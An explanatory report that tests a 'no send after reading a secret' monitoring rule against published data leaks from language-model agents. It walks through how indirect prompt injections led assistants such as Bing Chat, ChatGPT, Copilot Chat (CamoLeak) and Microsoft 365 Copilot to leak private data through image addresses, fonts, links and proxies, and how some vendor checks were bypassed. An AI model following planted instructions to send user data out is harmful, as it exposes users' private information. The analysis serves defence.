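# Would a "no send after reading a secret" rule have stopped the documented data leaks from language-model agents?

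## What does the rule forbid, and what kind of attack is it meant to stop?

An agent is a language model that can call tools, which are functions that read a mailbox, open a web page, query a database, run a command or send a message. The model picks a tool and writes its arguments, then a surrounding program runs the call and adds the result to the model's context, the text the model uses to produce its next step. People give agents access to private mail and files because agents are of little use without it. Since 2023, security researchers have repeatedly shown that an outsider can make an agent send this data away. One simple defence is to forbid the agent from sending anything once it has read a secret.

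### Agents, traces and planted instructions

In a hypothetical example, an assistant has access to the mail and files of one person, Dana. Dana asks it to summarize the morning's mail, and it makes three tool calls.

1. It reads the new mail. One message comes from a stranger and contains, below an ordinary enquiry, an instruction meant for the assistant: find Dana's tax file and mail the figures to an outside address.
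2. It opens the tax file.
3. It mails the figures to the outside address.

Dana then gets the summary and may notice nothing.

An agent's trace is the ordered record of its calls and their results. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) stores each step as a tool name, the arguments, the result and a position in the sequence. The second entry for Dana's assistant would hold the name of the file tool, the path of the tax file, the text of that file and the entry's position. A monitor is a program that receives the trace as it grows and can block the next event. It has no access to the model's reasons. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) states that its monitors neither observe nor constrain the model's internal reasoning.

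Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol, or MCP. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, introduced it in 2024 to connect AI applications with external systems (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). An MCP server is a program that offers tools to an agent through this protocol. The Model Context Protocol documentation uses "server" both for programs on the user's own machine, such as one that gives access to local files, and for programs on a company's platform. The model can discover the available tools and call them without a person choosing each one. Dana's mail tools and file tools might come from two MCP servers whose developers don't know of each other. The leak requires both servers, even though each can be harmless on its own.

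The stranger's email is an indirect prompt injection, a term introduced in *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023). The attacker puts manipulative text in an email, web page or document that the model will later read while working for somebody else, and so needs no access to the victim's system. In an ordinary prompt injection, the attacker types the text into the model directly. The paper attributes the weakness to a blurred line between data and instructions. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) explains that the user's request and the stranger's email end up in one sequence of tokens, the word fragments a model works on, and that models cannot reliably rank instructions by where they came from. The attack does not always work, because the same model can respond differently to the same input, but the attacker can try again by sending more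 emails.

Exfiltration is the movement of private data to someone not entitled to it. According to Willison, an agent is vulnerable to exfiltration when it has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. Dana's assistant has all three. Greshake and colleagues had already outlined nearly the same case in 2023, in which a personal assistant reads an email containing instructions, then follows them by looking up personal data and sending emails, with no human involved. Researchers have since published a range of attacks, including some that involve images in chat replies and others that involve coding tools.

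The rule applies only when an agent reads a secret and then tries to send data out. Its main attraction is that it doesn't depend on recognising the stranger's email as malicious, which is hard because an instruction can be phrased in so many ways.

### The rule as a two-state machine

The rule in this form dates from 2000, when Schneider worked out in *Enforceable Security Policies* which policies a program can enforce only by watching another program's steps and stopping it before it violates the policy. One motivating case was mobile code, such as a Java program downloaded over a network and run on the user's machine. To prevent such a program from leaking the user's data, a system might bar it from sending messages after it has read files. Schneider's first figure, "No Send after FileRead", shows this policy as an automaton, a diagram of states connected by arrows.

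The automaton has two states, "no file read" and "file read", and starts in the first. In that state it accepts every step, and a file read moves it to "file read". From then on, it stays in that state and accepts every step except a send, which it rejects.

The automaton can serve as a monitor by running alongside the program and taking each step as input before the program executes it. Here is Dana's case, with "secret" in place of "file".

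| Event | Kind of event | State before | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the new mail | neither | no secret read | allowed, state unchanged |
| 2. Open the tax file | read of a secret | no secret read | allowed, state becomes "secret read" |
| 3. Mail the figures out | send | secret read | no arrow for this event, blocked |

The monitor stops the attack at its last step. By then the model is already following the planted instruction and has the tax figures in its context, but it has not sent them.

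The first row reflects a choice not to label the inbox as secret. Mail is private too, so someone could reasonably label it as secret. The automaton would then change state at event 1 and still block event 3, but it would also block every reply that Dana asks the assistant to write after reading a message. The automaton does not define which events count as reads of a secret and which as sends. Somebody has to decide that in advance, and the verdict depends heavily on the decision.

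Schneider's monitor terminates the offending program. For an agent, it is more natural to refuse only the forbidden call and let the work continue, but the monitor must refuse that call every time. In one setting that Elkoussy and Perez tested, the monitor blocks a forbidden call with a warning, then allows it if the agent repeats it with the same arguments. That is sensible for their purpose, getting agents to follow a work procedure, but it would be useless against a hijacked agent, which could make the call again.

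### The rule as a formula

Temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events, puts the rule in one line:

G(readSecret → G ¬send)

Here readSecret is true of an event that reads a secret, and send is true of an event that transmits something to the outside. The sign ¬ means "not", → means "if … then", and G, for "globally", means "at this event and at every later one". The whole line means that if any event in the trace reads a secret, neither that event nor any later one is a send.

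An equivalent form refers to the past:

G(send → ¬O readSecret)

O, for "once", means "at this event or an earlier one", so when the agent sends, it must not have read a secret at or before that event. The two formulas forbid the same traces. A trace violates each formula exactly when event i reads a secret and event j is a send, for some i no later than j. In Dana's trace, i is 2 and j is 3.

The past form suits a monitor because the monitor can use only past events when it decides whether to allow an action. *Synthesizing Monitors for Safety Properties* (Havelund and Rosu, 2002) gives an algorithm that checks any such past-time formula in time proportional to the length of the trace, using a fixed amount of memory. The no-send rule needs only one bit. Schneider also writes out a version of this kind, with a single variable that starts at 0 and changes when the program reads a file.

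The no-send rule is broken as soon as the agent proposes the send, so a monitor can act before the message leaves. Some other rules about order are harder to enforce. Elkoussy and Perez use the example G(search → F cite), which requires every search to be followed eventually (F) by a citation. No monitor can declare that rule broken before the run ends, because the citation might still come.

The automaton and the formula differ in one case, when a single event, such as a shell command that opens a file and uploads it, both reads a secret and sends it. Schneider's automaton accepts this event because its starting state allows any file read, and it changes state only afterwards. The formula forbids it because G includes the present event. The formula is clearly better for preventing leaks, so the rule should be read that way.

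### What the rule leaves out

The rule applies even when there is no attacker. If Dana has the assistant look up a figure in the tax file and then asks it to tell a colleague that lunch is at one, the monitor blocks the message, even though nothing in it comes from the tax file. This is because the rule is an event-order rule, which allows or forbids events based on which events came before them, regardless of their content.

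Dana's real concern is information flow, meaning whether the data sent depends on the data read. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) is about tracking an attacker's text through an agent, but it distinguishes two kinds of flow that apply equally well to secrets. A flow is explicit if pieces of the original appear in the output, perhaps in altered form. It is implicit if the original influences the decision to produce the output without appearing in it. If the assistant mails the tax figures, the flow is explicit. If it follows an instruction in the planted email to write "see you Monday" when Dana owes tax and "see you Tuesday" otherwise, the flow is implicit, and a filter that searches outgoing mail for numbers from the tax file would miss it. The no-send rule blocks both messages, as well as the one about lunch.

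A monitor cannot directly check whether information flows from a file to a message because, as Schneider explains, that depends partly on what the message would have been in other possible runs. "See you Monday" leaks something about Dana's taxes only if a different tax file would have produced a different message, and the monitor has a trace of only one run. In Schneider's account, monitors that purport to prevent information flow therefore enforce a stricter policy that implies the absence of flow. Such a policy can also forbid runs in which nothing leaks.

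Among current agent designs, *ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) comes closest to the pure order rule. In its worked example, an agent queries a database and then updates a project page on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Both tools are benign, and the task permits each call on its own. The system denies the update because it follows a sensitive read and no exception covers the pair. The paper describes the danger as data flowing to an outside service, but the printed rule checks only the types of the two events and their order. It does not compare the text of the update with the records. A version of the checker without rules about combinations of calls still judged all 12 single-call scenarios correctly, but it wrongly allowed 4 of the 8 scenarios with several calls. The scenarios are few, and Ravindran and Deochake designed them together with the rules, so these results illustrate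 the weakness of checking calls one at a time more than they measure it. Still, a check on event 3 alone could not tell Dana's stolen figures from figures that Dana had meant to send.

Flow tracking can be almost as coarse as the order rule. The scheme in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) labels the agent's entire context as secret once the agent has read a single secret record. This is reasonable because any part of a language model's context can influence any later word, but it means that the label carries about as much information as the automaton's one bit. The scheme still differs from the order rule in that it checks an outgoing call's destination, and where necessary its content, before letting the call proceed. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) departs further from the order rule. Its example policy denies an action only if the action sends information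 to an external recipient, untrusted input has influenced it, and it carries sensitive information. Dana's message about lunch would pass, provided that the monitor can do the hard part and correctly determine that the message carries no sensitive information.

The order rule avoids that difficulty by forbidding every send after the agent reads a secret, whatever the send contains. Nothing the agent sends can then depend on the secret, however the model might paraphrase or encode it. As Schneider states, this holds only if the policy covers every way of reading a secret and every way of sending data. There may be many ways to send, "some obvious and others buried deep within the bowels of the target", and whoever writes the policy has to find them all. The monitor's input must also match what the program does, and the program must be unable to tamper with the monitor.

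This condition is hard to meet for a language-model agent. Willison calls the ways a tool could pass data to an outsider almost limitless, and gives as examples a request to a web service, loading an image, and a link for the user to click. Reads can also go undetected. An application may place a private document in the context without any tool call. An agent may also carry notes from an earlier conversation into a new one, where a newly started automaton is back in its first state even though the agent still has the secret.

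Such gaps do more damage to the no-send rule than to some other order rules. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) enforces requirements such as confirming a customer's identity before opening an order. If the trace omits that confirmation, the monitor refuses a legitimate request and somebody complains. Under the no-send rule, if the trace doesn't show that Dana's assistant opened the tax file, the automaton stays in its first state and the monitor allows the email, so nobody has a reason to look for the missing record.

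## How can one tell whether the rule would have stopped a published attack?

One can test a published attack by listing its events in order, as in Dana's case, and running the two-state automaton over them. The monitor blocks the leak only if four conditions hold.

1. The read reaches the monitor as an entry in the trace.
2. The read carries the label "secret".
3. The send reaches the monitor, with the label "send", before any data leaves.
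4. The read and the send both fall within the history that the monitor keeps.

The first three restate Schneider's conditions for the original automaton. The fourth is needed because a newly started automaton has no record of earlier conversations.

Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that works with a company's files, sometimes summarized a file without the company's audit log properly recording that it had opened the file. Zack Korman, of the security-training company Pistachio, noticed this in July 2025. According to Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, a user only had to ask Copilot not to link to the file, and the log stayed empty. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) instead describes the gap as an audit event that lacked the file's name. An audit log doesn't block anything by itself, but a monitor that relied on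 this one could not have detected that a secret file had entered the model's context.

Sends can bypass a monitor too. Telegram and Slack preview links by making a request to the linked site. PromptArmor, a security firm, points out that a planted instruction can make an agent reply with a link that has private data appended to its address. The preview request then delivers the data to the site as soon as the reply appears, without a click. A monitor that receives only tool calls cannot block this leak, because the link is in the agent's reply to its user.

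The history condition can fail when an agent keeps files between conversations. Suppose Dana's assistant copies the tax figures into a notes file on Monday and mails the notes on Tuesday, in a new conversation. A monitor that starts Tuesday's conversation with an empty history allows the mail unless the notes file is itself labeled "secret". *Flowsh* (2026), a command shell for agents, keeps labels on files after a command ends so that it can track data across sessions. The 400 test scenarios released with *Ghost in the Agent*, from 20 agent frameworks, include cases where an agent reuses data in a later session or another agent picks it up.

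### The narrow and the wide reading

Whether the conditions hold depends heavily on how the tools are labeled, and two careful people could label the same tools differently. The narrow reading of the rule labels tools by their stated purpose, so only calls meant to read private data are reads, and only calls meant to transmit or publish are sends. The wide reading counts a read whenever private data enters the model's context, and a send whenever data goes into a channel that an outsider can observe.

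| Event | Narrow reading | Wide reading |
|---|---|---|
| The agent opens Dana's tax file | read | read |
| The agent reads Dana's mailbox | read | read |
| The application adds a private document to the context without a tool call | no label | read |
| The agent sends an email or posts on a public page | send | send |
| The agent opens a web page | no label | send |
| The agent's reply makes the browser load an image from an outside site | no label | send |
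| The agent's reply is plain text that only Dana sees | no label | no label |

The mailbox counts as secret under both readings, unlike in the first run of Dana's case, because a mail tool exists to read private mail.

Without the exception in the last row, an agent could not answer its user after reading a private file. *SPA* (2026), a design for agents that persist from one request to the next, treats display to the user as an output channel, but it checks each displayed item against a policy rather than blocking them all. The exception also depends on the application, because a reply containing a link may leak data in a chat window that loads previews but be harmless in one that doesn't.

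Developers already use labels close to the wide ones. In the basic design in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), once any tool returns confidential data, the whole conversation becomes confidential and the agent is restricted in which tools it may call. The paper treats this as a serious limitation, and its improved design, FIDES, stores such results in variables outside the conversation. The security company Snyk classes a tool that makes ordinary web requests as a "public sink" because the address can carry data. Its research division, Invariant Labs (2025), considers whether an attacker could use a tool for exfiltration, which is a broader test than the tool's intended purpose. OpenAI checks the searches and page visits of its Deep Research agent for information learned in the conversation. If the check finds any, OpenAI asks the user to confirm or blocks the step.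 Under the wide reading, the no-send rule is much less selective because it would refuse every search and page visit after the agent reads a secret.

### Why the labels are hard to get right

Fetching a web page sends data as well as reading it, because the request includes the page's address, which the site's owner can find in the server's logs. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains how an attacker can get the model to request an address that contains, for example, the title of a private document. The request may happen in the background, when an image or a link preview loads. *Agent libOS* (2026), a system for running agents, requires each operation to be declared as inward, outward, both or neither. A web fetch would have to count as both, whereas opening a local file can be purely inward.

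MCP tools come with much less information. A Model Context Protocol (2026) blog post describes four yes-or-no hints that a developer can attach to a tool. One marks a tool as "read-only", meaning that it changes nothing. A web-fetching tool can be correctly marked read-only and still leak data through the web address it requests. Another hint marks a tool as "open-world", meaning that it interacts with outside entities. This is closer to a "send" label, but it also covers tools that only bring data in, and "outside" can mean outside the company or outside the user's machine.

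None of the four hints marks private data. The post's example policy, "open-world tools are blocked in sessions that have accessed private data", is almost the no-send rule, but a client could not apply it from the current hints alone. Five proposals for new labels were open in March 2026, including one for secrets and one from GitHub and OpenAI for trust and sensitivity. In late November 2026, the Model Context Protocol index of accepted and final proposals included none of the five. Even a complete set of hints would have limited value, since many developers leave hints out and a malicious developer can set false ones.

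A single tool may also read both public and private data. *GitHub MCP Exploited* (Invariant Labs, 2025) describes an attack in which the agent used one MCP server to read a stranger's bug report in a public repository and then the user's private repositories. If everything from that server is labeled secret, the agent cannot reply to a public bug report after reading it. If nothing from the server is labeled secret, the rule does not stop the leak. *Flowsh* requires this choice because it assigns one label to each endpoint, so all data from GitHub gets the same label. A monitor could use the arguments of each call, which name the repository, but it would also have to know which repositories are private. When the choice of label determines whether the rule would have stopped an attack, the verdict has to include the label assumed.

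Classification mistakes add to the problem. Kekatos and colleagues classified tools by keywords in their names, and the results matched hand-made labels for 47 of 54 tools. The keywords identified only four of the six tools that export data, and the no-send rule would not block data sent through the two they missed. An earlier version of the keyword list included "ack", for "acknowledge", as a sign that somebody had approved an action. Because "slack" contains "ack", 595 calls that invited people to a Slack workspace or removed them counted as approvals, and each one suppressed every later alarm in its run.

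### Three verdicts

The rule can stop an attack under the narrow reading, only under the wide reading, or under neither. Variants of Dana's case show the difference.

- **Stopped under the narrow reading:** the assistant opens the tax file and mails the figures to the attacker. Both calls do what their tools are for, so both have labels.
- **Stopped only under the wide reading:** the assistant opens the tax file, then visits a page on the attacker's site with the figures in the address. The narrow reading has no "send" label for the visit.
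- **Not stopped under either:** Dana asks the assistant to follow a setup guide on a web page, and an instruction planted there makes it install a program. The program later finds the tax file and uploads it. The file never enters the model's context, and the upload is not one of the agent's steps.

The wide reading adds labels and removes none, so it stops every attack that the narrow reading stops. It also favors the rule, because it assumes that the monitor receives timely reports of the application's automatic retrievals and replies. The added labels cannot stop an event that never reaches the monitor, such as the upload by the installed program.

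"Stopped" refers only to the leak. The hijacked agent may still delete Dana's files or give Dana a false summary.

### What a log would need to record

One needs a detailed log of an attack to say with confidence whether the rule would have stopped it. Kekatos and colleagues (October 2026) replayed recorded agent runs against formal rules and found that the recordings lacked much of the information needed to check rules about past events. They propose that a log record at least twelve things about each event. Six describe the call itself: when it happened, who made it, which tool it used, what it did, what it acted on and who received the result. The other six are the source, identifiers for any approval and for the session, the system's state before and after the event, and a trust domain, which helps to tell trusted tool results from other text.

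For the no-send rule, the tool and action help classify an event as a read or a send, the object identifies what the agent read, and the recipient shows who got the data. The session identifier helps determine whether the monitor's history would still have included the read. The exact time matters less because the rule depends only on the order of events. Elkoussy and Perez's trace format has no separate fields for object and recipient, so an analyst would have to extract them from the call's arguments or result.

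Existing recordings lack much of the information that the twelve fields require. AgentDojo is a test suite in which agents do office tasks while planted instructions try to divert them. Kekatos and colleagues could identify the object in 36% of its recorded runs and the recipient or payee in 39%. None of the three collections they audited, including AgentDojo, had real timestamps. Adding fields would not always help. An approval field would stay empty in AgentDojo because the user sends only one message, at the start of each run, and never has a chance to approve an action that the agent proposes.

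The schema has no field for whether an object is private, so anyone testing the no-send rule would also need a list of secret objects.

### Limits of the evidence

Few discoverers publish a full trace of an attack. Invariant Labs did so for the GitHub attack, but in most cases one has to reconstruct the order of events from the discoverer's prose and screenshots. One can therefore test the rule only on attacks whose discoverers have published a report detailed enough to establish that order. A second-hand summary may omit the step that determines whether the rule would have stopped the attack.

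Vendors could fill in the missing steps, but they seldom describe how their products work internally. Microsoft rated the Copilot logging flaw "important" and scheduled a full fix for August 2025, but according to Pistachio, it issued no CVE number (the public identifier for a software flaw) and had no plans to tell customers. Pistachio later learned that Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity had disclosed the same flaw a year earlier. When the verdict on an attack depends on how a product fills the model's context, outsiders may have to infer it.

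Most of the cases are demonstrations by researchers. Invariant Labs planted the bug report in a demo repository and attacked a demo account. Claude Desktop, the application tested, asks users to confirm each tool call by default, although Invariant Labs notes that many users allow every call and stop watching. A demonstration like this is good evidence that a sequence of events is possible, which is enough to test the rule against that sequence, but it provides little evidence of how often the sequence happens to real users.

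In April 2026 Google reported finding a small number of planted instructions on the public web aimed at stealing data, and little sign of the more advanced methods that researchers had published. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that the security company Forcepoint found no sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, though Google's count of malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. These findings do not cover private email, where Dana's attacker would work.

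A verdict also rests on the assumption that the attacker does not adapt. The attacker designed the recorded attack for a system without the rule, and one who knew about the rule might choose another channel. This especially weakens the verdict "stopped under the narrow reading", because the attacker may only need to put the data in a web address instead of an email. OpenAI expects attackers to keep adapting to its link checks. An agent that cannot make one call may also try another, and Kekatos and colleagues leave open whether this would happen in their own replays.

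Counting the verdicts does not give the share of all attacks that the rule would stop, because researchers mostly publish attacks that worked and are more likely to write up a new technique than another use of an old one. Estimating that share requires a defined population. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses and two indexes of internet servers for 3,963 phrases typical of planted instructions. They reviewed 31,206 matches and confirmed 15,387 of them.

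Even with a population that large, the result depends on whether one counts instructions, hosts or templates. The main web crawl contained 12,075 planted instructions, but they came from only 285 hosts, and across all the sources 54 templates accounted for 95% of cases. Many had nothing to do with theft, including about 4,000 meant to protect a site's data and 3,000 meant to identify AI bots. The published leaks from agents are not a sample from any such population, so a rule that stopped six out of ten of them might stop far more or far fewer than 60% of real attacks.

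## Would the rule have stopped leaks through images in chat replies?

Some of the earliest published leaks needed only an image in a chatbot's reply. The narrow reading of the rule would have stopped none of them, because no tool sends the data. The wide reading could have stopped them, but often only by banning outside images from the start of the conversation.

### How loading an image sends data

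Many chat applications display the model's replies as Markdown, a plain-text notation for headings, links and images. To show an image, the model writes a reference containing the image's web address. When the application displays the reply, the user's browser automatically requests the image from that address. The request gives the server's owner the full address, including any private text the model has written into it.

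Suppose Dana types some tax figures into a chat and later asks the assistant to summarize a web page. An instruction hidden in the page makes the assistant add an image whose address contains the figures to its summary. The image can be a single transparent pixel, so Dana doesn't notice it.

| Event | Tool call? | Narrow reading | Wide reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Dana types the figures into the chat | no | no label | read |
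| 2. The assistant fetches the web page | yes | no label | send |
| 3. The assistant's reply makes Dana's browser request the image | no | no label | send |

The agent's trace contains only event 2, which has no label under the narrow reading, so the automaton is still in its first state when the figures leak.

The wide reading blocks event 2, because Dana's figures are already in the context. The planted instruction never reaches the model, but Dana doesn't get the summary either. If Dana had pasted the page's text into the chat, there would be no event 2 to block, and the monitor would have to stop event 3 instead.

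### The cases of 2023

One of the first reported attacks needed only pasted text. Samoilenko, in *New prompt injection attack on ChatGPT web version*, described a website that secretly adds an instruction to any text a visitor copies. When the visitor pastes the text into ChatGPT, the instruction makes the model attach an invisible image that carries data from the conversation. A persistent version attaches such an image to every later answer, so the attacker also receives messages the user writes after the attack begins. Samoilenko tested this on the version of ChatGPT released on 14 March 2023, and Willison (2023) drew attention to it on 14 April.

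ChatGPT called no tools in this attack, so it was not acting as an agent, and a trace of its tool calls would have been empty. Samoilenko found it easy to send out the user's earlier messages or code but very difficult to send passwords or access keys, and the same instruction did not always work.

Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who writes the blog Embrace The Red, found the weakness independently in early April 2023. In the demonstration in his post *Bing Chat*, a user opens a web page and discusses it with Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant. An instruction on the page, which could be a reader's comment or an advertisement, takes effect at once, but the image appears only two turns later. The image's address carries an encoded summary of the page and the conversation, including a secret from further down the page. A monitor would therefore have to keep its state across turns.

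Rehberger reported the flaw to Microsoft on 8 April and learned on 15 June that Microsoft had fixed it. A later post, Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, dates the fix to May. At least part of the fix was a content security policy, in which a web page lists the domains from which the browser may load its images and other content. Bing Chat's policy allowed images from only four Bing domains. When Rehberger repeated the earlier attacks, they failed.

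OpenAI responded differently to Rehberger's 9 April report of the image problem, eventually replying that displaying such images was a feature and that it planned no change. ChatGPT had just gained plugins, which let it fetch outside content such as web pages and video transcripts, so an attacker no longer needed the user to paste anything. Rehberger's *ChatGPT Plugins* shows an instruction in fetched content making ChatGPT summarize the conversation and put the summary in an image address. The leaked text included a phrase the user had typed earlier.

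Microsoft faced the problem again that summer in Azure AI Playground, a site where developers try out models. The attack again relied on pasted text, because the site couldn't fetch outside content. Rehberger reported it on 24 July, and Microsoft completed a fix on 13 September. According to Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Fixes Data Exfiltration Vulnerability in Azure AI Playground*, the fix apparently inserted a space into the image notation so the site no longer treated it as an image.

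OpenAI introduced a partial defense in December 2023. ChatGPT's web application began to check with an OpenAI server whether an image's address was safe before displaying the image. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability* found that this stopped the original attack but that some images from arbitrary domains still loaded. Rehberger tried a separate image address for each of 36 letters and digits, and nine passed the check. A demonstration then sent the word "hi", one letter per image.

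Nine addresses are enough to send any text. They form 81 ordered pairs, so two images can encode any of the 36 characters if the requests reach the server in order. This is slow, and a long row of images might attract attention, but checking each address separately doesn't prevent the leak unless the check rejects nearly all of them. OpenAI had put the new check in the web application, so the iPhone app had none.

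### GitHub Copilot Chat and CamoLeak

GitHub Copilot Chat answers programmers' questions about their code. Rehberger found that its extension for the code editor VS Code followed instructions hidden in the source files it analyzed. Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot Chat* describes an attack in which a comment in a file makes the assistant put details from earlier in the chat into an image address. Rehberger reported the flaw on 25 February 2024, and GitHub confirmed a fix on 12 June.

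Embrace The Red inferred that that fix stopped Copilot Chat from displaying Markdown images altogether, while Willison, in *GitHub Copilot Chat*, described it as a block on images from untrusted domains. Such a block can be bypassed if a trusted domain can pass requests on to an outsider, and a year later an attack on the version of Copilot Chat built into GitHub's website used that kind of bypass.

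The security company Legit Security found this attack, CamoLeak, in June 2025. An outsider hides an instruction in the description of a pull request, a proposed change to a project's code. The instruction goes in a comment that readers can't see, which GitHub officially supports and Copilot still reads. When another user asks Copilot about the pull request, Copilot follows the instruction with that user's permissions, which can include access to private repositories.

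GitHub's content security policy stopped the simple version of the leak, because it blocked images from outside GitHub's own domains. But projects often include outside pictures in their documentation, and GitHub displays these through Camo, a proxy server that fetches them. GitHub gives each picture a new address on the proxy with a cryptographic signature, and the proxy rejects any address without a valid signature. Copilot could not compute a signature, so it could not create a working address with private text in it.

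Legit Security's *CamoLeak* explains how the attack got around this. The attacker had GitHub produce a signed address for each letter and symbol in advance and put the whole set into the hidden instruction. Copilot then spelled out the private text as a row of invisible images. None of the addresses contained private text, but each led the proxy to request a different picture from the attacker's server, and the order of the requests revealed the text. (ZombieAgent, a later attack on ChatGPT, used prepared addresses too, but made the agent open them as web pages.)

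In the demonstrations, Copilot leaked the description of an unfixed security flaw from a private project. It also searched a user's code for cloud access keys and leaked the result. GitHub fixed the problem by 14 August by completely disabling images in Copilot Chat. The OECD's *GitHub Copilot Chat Vulnerability Exposes Private Code and Secrets* (2025) records that the details became public in October.

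A monitor that refuses every outside image after the agent reads private data would have stopped CamoLeak at the image that carried the first letter. A filter that searched each image address for private text would have missed the leak, because the addresses contained none.

### The verdicts

The rule would stop none of these attacks under the narrow reading, but it would stop all of them under the wide reading if the monitor controls what the application displays. The table shows the point at which the monitor would intervene and adds two cases from 2025.

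| Attack | What leaked | Did a tool call read it? | Event that the wide reading blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT with pasted text, 2023 | the user's messages | no | image request |
| Bing Chat, 2023 | the open page and the conversation | none reported | image request |
| ChatGPT plugins, 2023 | the conversation | no | the plugin's page fetch |
| GitHub Copilot Chat, 2024 | earlier parts of the chat | no | image request |
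| ChatGPT with saved history, 2025 | earlier conversations | no | page fetch or image request |
| Cline, 2025 | a file of secrets | yes | image request |
| CamoLeak, 2025 | private repositories | yes | first image request |

Cline is a coding agent that runs on the programmer's own machine. Embrace The Red's *Cline* describes an attack in which the agent reads a file of secrets and puts the contents in an image address, without asking for approval. Even under the narrow reading, this counts as a read, so the automaton moves to "secret read". It stays in that state because no send appears in the trace. CamoLeak has the same pattern if the labels distinguish private repositories from public ones.

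In most of the other cases, the secret is the conversation itself, so someone has to decide when a conversation becomes secret. To treat Dana's tax figures as private and a question about the tallest building as harmless, a monitor would have to judge content, which the order rule was supposed to make unnecessary. The safe choice is to count everything the user types as secret, but then the first message puts the automaton in its second state.

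Sometimes the secret is already in the model's context when the session starts. Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection* found that ChatGPT draws on past chats by placing information from them in the system prompt, the text that the model receives before the user's first message. The system prompt also contains "memories", facts that ChatGPT has saved about the user. In the demonstration, a planted instruction makes ChatGPT copy recent conversations from the system prompt into an image address. No tool fetches these conversations during the session, so a monitor that started in the "no secret read" state would be wrong from the beginning.

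The monitor would have to start in the "secret read" state, which the automaton never leaves. In the formula G(readSecret → G ¬send), if readSecret is true at the first event, the whole line reduces to

G ¬send

which forbids every send at all times. The order of events no longer matters, and the monitor has nothing to remember. For chat replies, this is simply a ban on external images. Applied consistently, the wide reading would also stop an assistant with saved memories from opening any web page, even if the user's first message asked for one.

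### What controlling the display involves

To enforce such a ban, the monitor would have to act on the model's output before it reaches the screen, while the model is still writing, because chat applications display a reply as it is written. Microsoft 365 Copilot's search function had a safeguard that turned any web-page code in a reply into harmless plain text, but only after the reply was complete. *SearchLeak*, published by the data-security company Varonis in June 2026, describes an attack in which the browser had already requested an image by then. The victim clicks a link to a genuine Microsoft page, and Copilot follows an instruction in the link, searches the victim's mail, and puts the title of an email in an image address. The title, which can include a login code, leaks when the browser requests the image.

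The ban must also cover more than images. In late 2025 Rehberger examined a feature of Microsoft 365 Copilot that previews web pages inside the chat. It removed ordinary images but still loaded background pictures and fonts, which are also requested by address. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* describes an attack in which a shared Word document made Copilot find an email and put its contents in the address of a font. The preview initially required a click, but an added instruction made Copilot open it automatically. Rehberger reported the problem on 16 October 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on 5 March 2026.

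The same reply may also appear in several places. PromptArmor found that OpenAI's log viewer for developers displayed Markdown images from recorded replies. A monitor in the original application could correctly flag a suspicious reply for review, and the data would still leak from a developer's browser when they opened the log to inspect it, possibly days later.

A leak that requires the user to click a link is harder to classify. Before finding the image method, Legit Security got Copilot to write a link containing private data, which leaked when the user clicked the link. A ban on external images does not prevent this. Google's Gemini assistant does not load external images from replies, but *Exploiting Markdown Injection in AI agents*, by the security company Checkmarx, reports that Gemini can still produce links with private data in the address. When Checkmarx reported this to Google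 in October 2025, Google closed the report and called a fix infeasible. The wide reading of the rule could count such links as sends, since an outsider observes the click, but an assistant that had read anything private could then never give its user a link to an outside site.

### How the vendors' fixes compare

GitHub's response to CamoLeak has the same effect on images as an automaton that starts in the "secret read" state. It is stricter than the wide reading of the rule required in this case, which would have allowed images until Copilot opened something private. GitHub chose the simpler ban, which needs no labels and can't fail because of a missed read.

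A content security policy also applies regardless of what the model has read, but it blocks only some destinations. Bing Chat could still show pictures it had generated for the user, because they came from Bing's own servers. The browser enforces the policy, so a hijacked model cannot override it. The weak point is the list of trusted domains. CamoLeak sent data through GitHub's own proxy, and SearchLeak used a Bing feature that fetches a picture from any address the user supplies. The browser sent its request to Bing, as the policy allowed, and Bing's server then requested an attacker's address that contained the email title. Rehberger also found that the policy for Microsoft 365 Copilot varied with the site that hosted it and was often too permissive.

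The wide reading avoids this problem only if requests to trusted domains are labeled as sends whenever those domains can relay data. Whoever writes the labels would have to know that Bing's image search contacts outside servers, a fact that the people who wrote Microsoft's policy evidently did not know or overlooked. Banning every image that a reply loads over the network would be safer, but it would also block harmless pictures from the vendor's own servers.

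OpenAI's address check falls between these approaches. The 2025 attack on saved history got past this check by using a Microsoft cloud-storage domain that OpenAI treated as safe, even though anyone can open an account there and read its logs. Rehberger had reported ways around the check in October 2024. According to Embrace The Red's later account, Google and OpenAI now use search indexes to limit automatic loading to addresses that are already public. A new address containing Dana's figures would fail that test, though an attacker may still be able to leak small amounts of data through addresses prepared in advance. OpenAI calls its check one layer of a broader defense. Unlike the order rule, the check can let an ordinary picture from a public site load after the user has typed something private.

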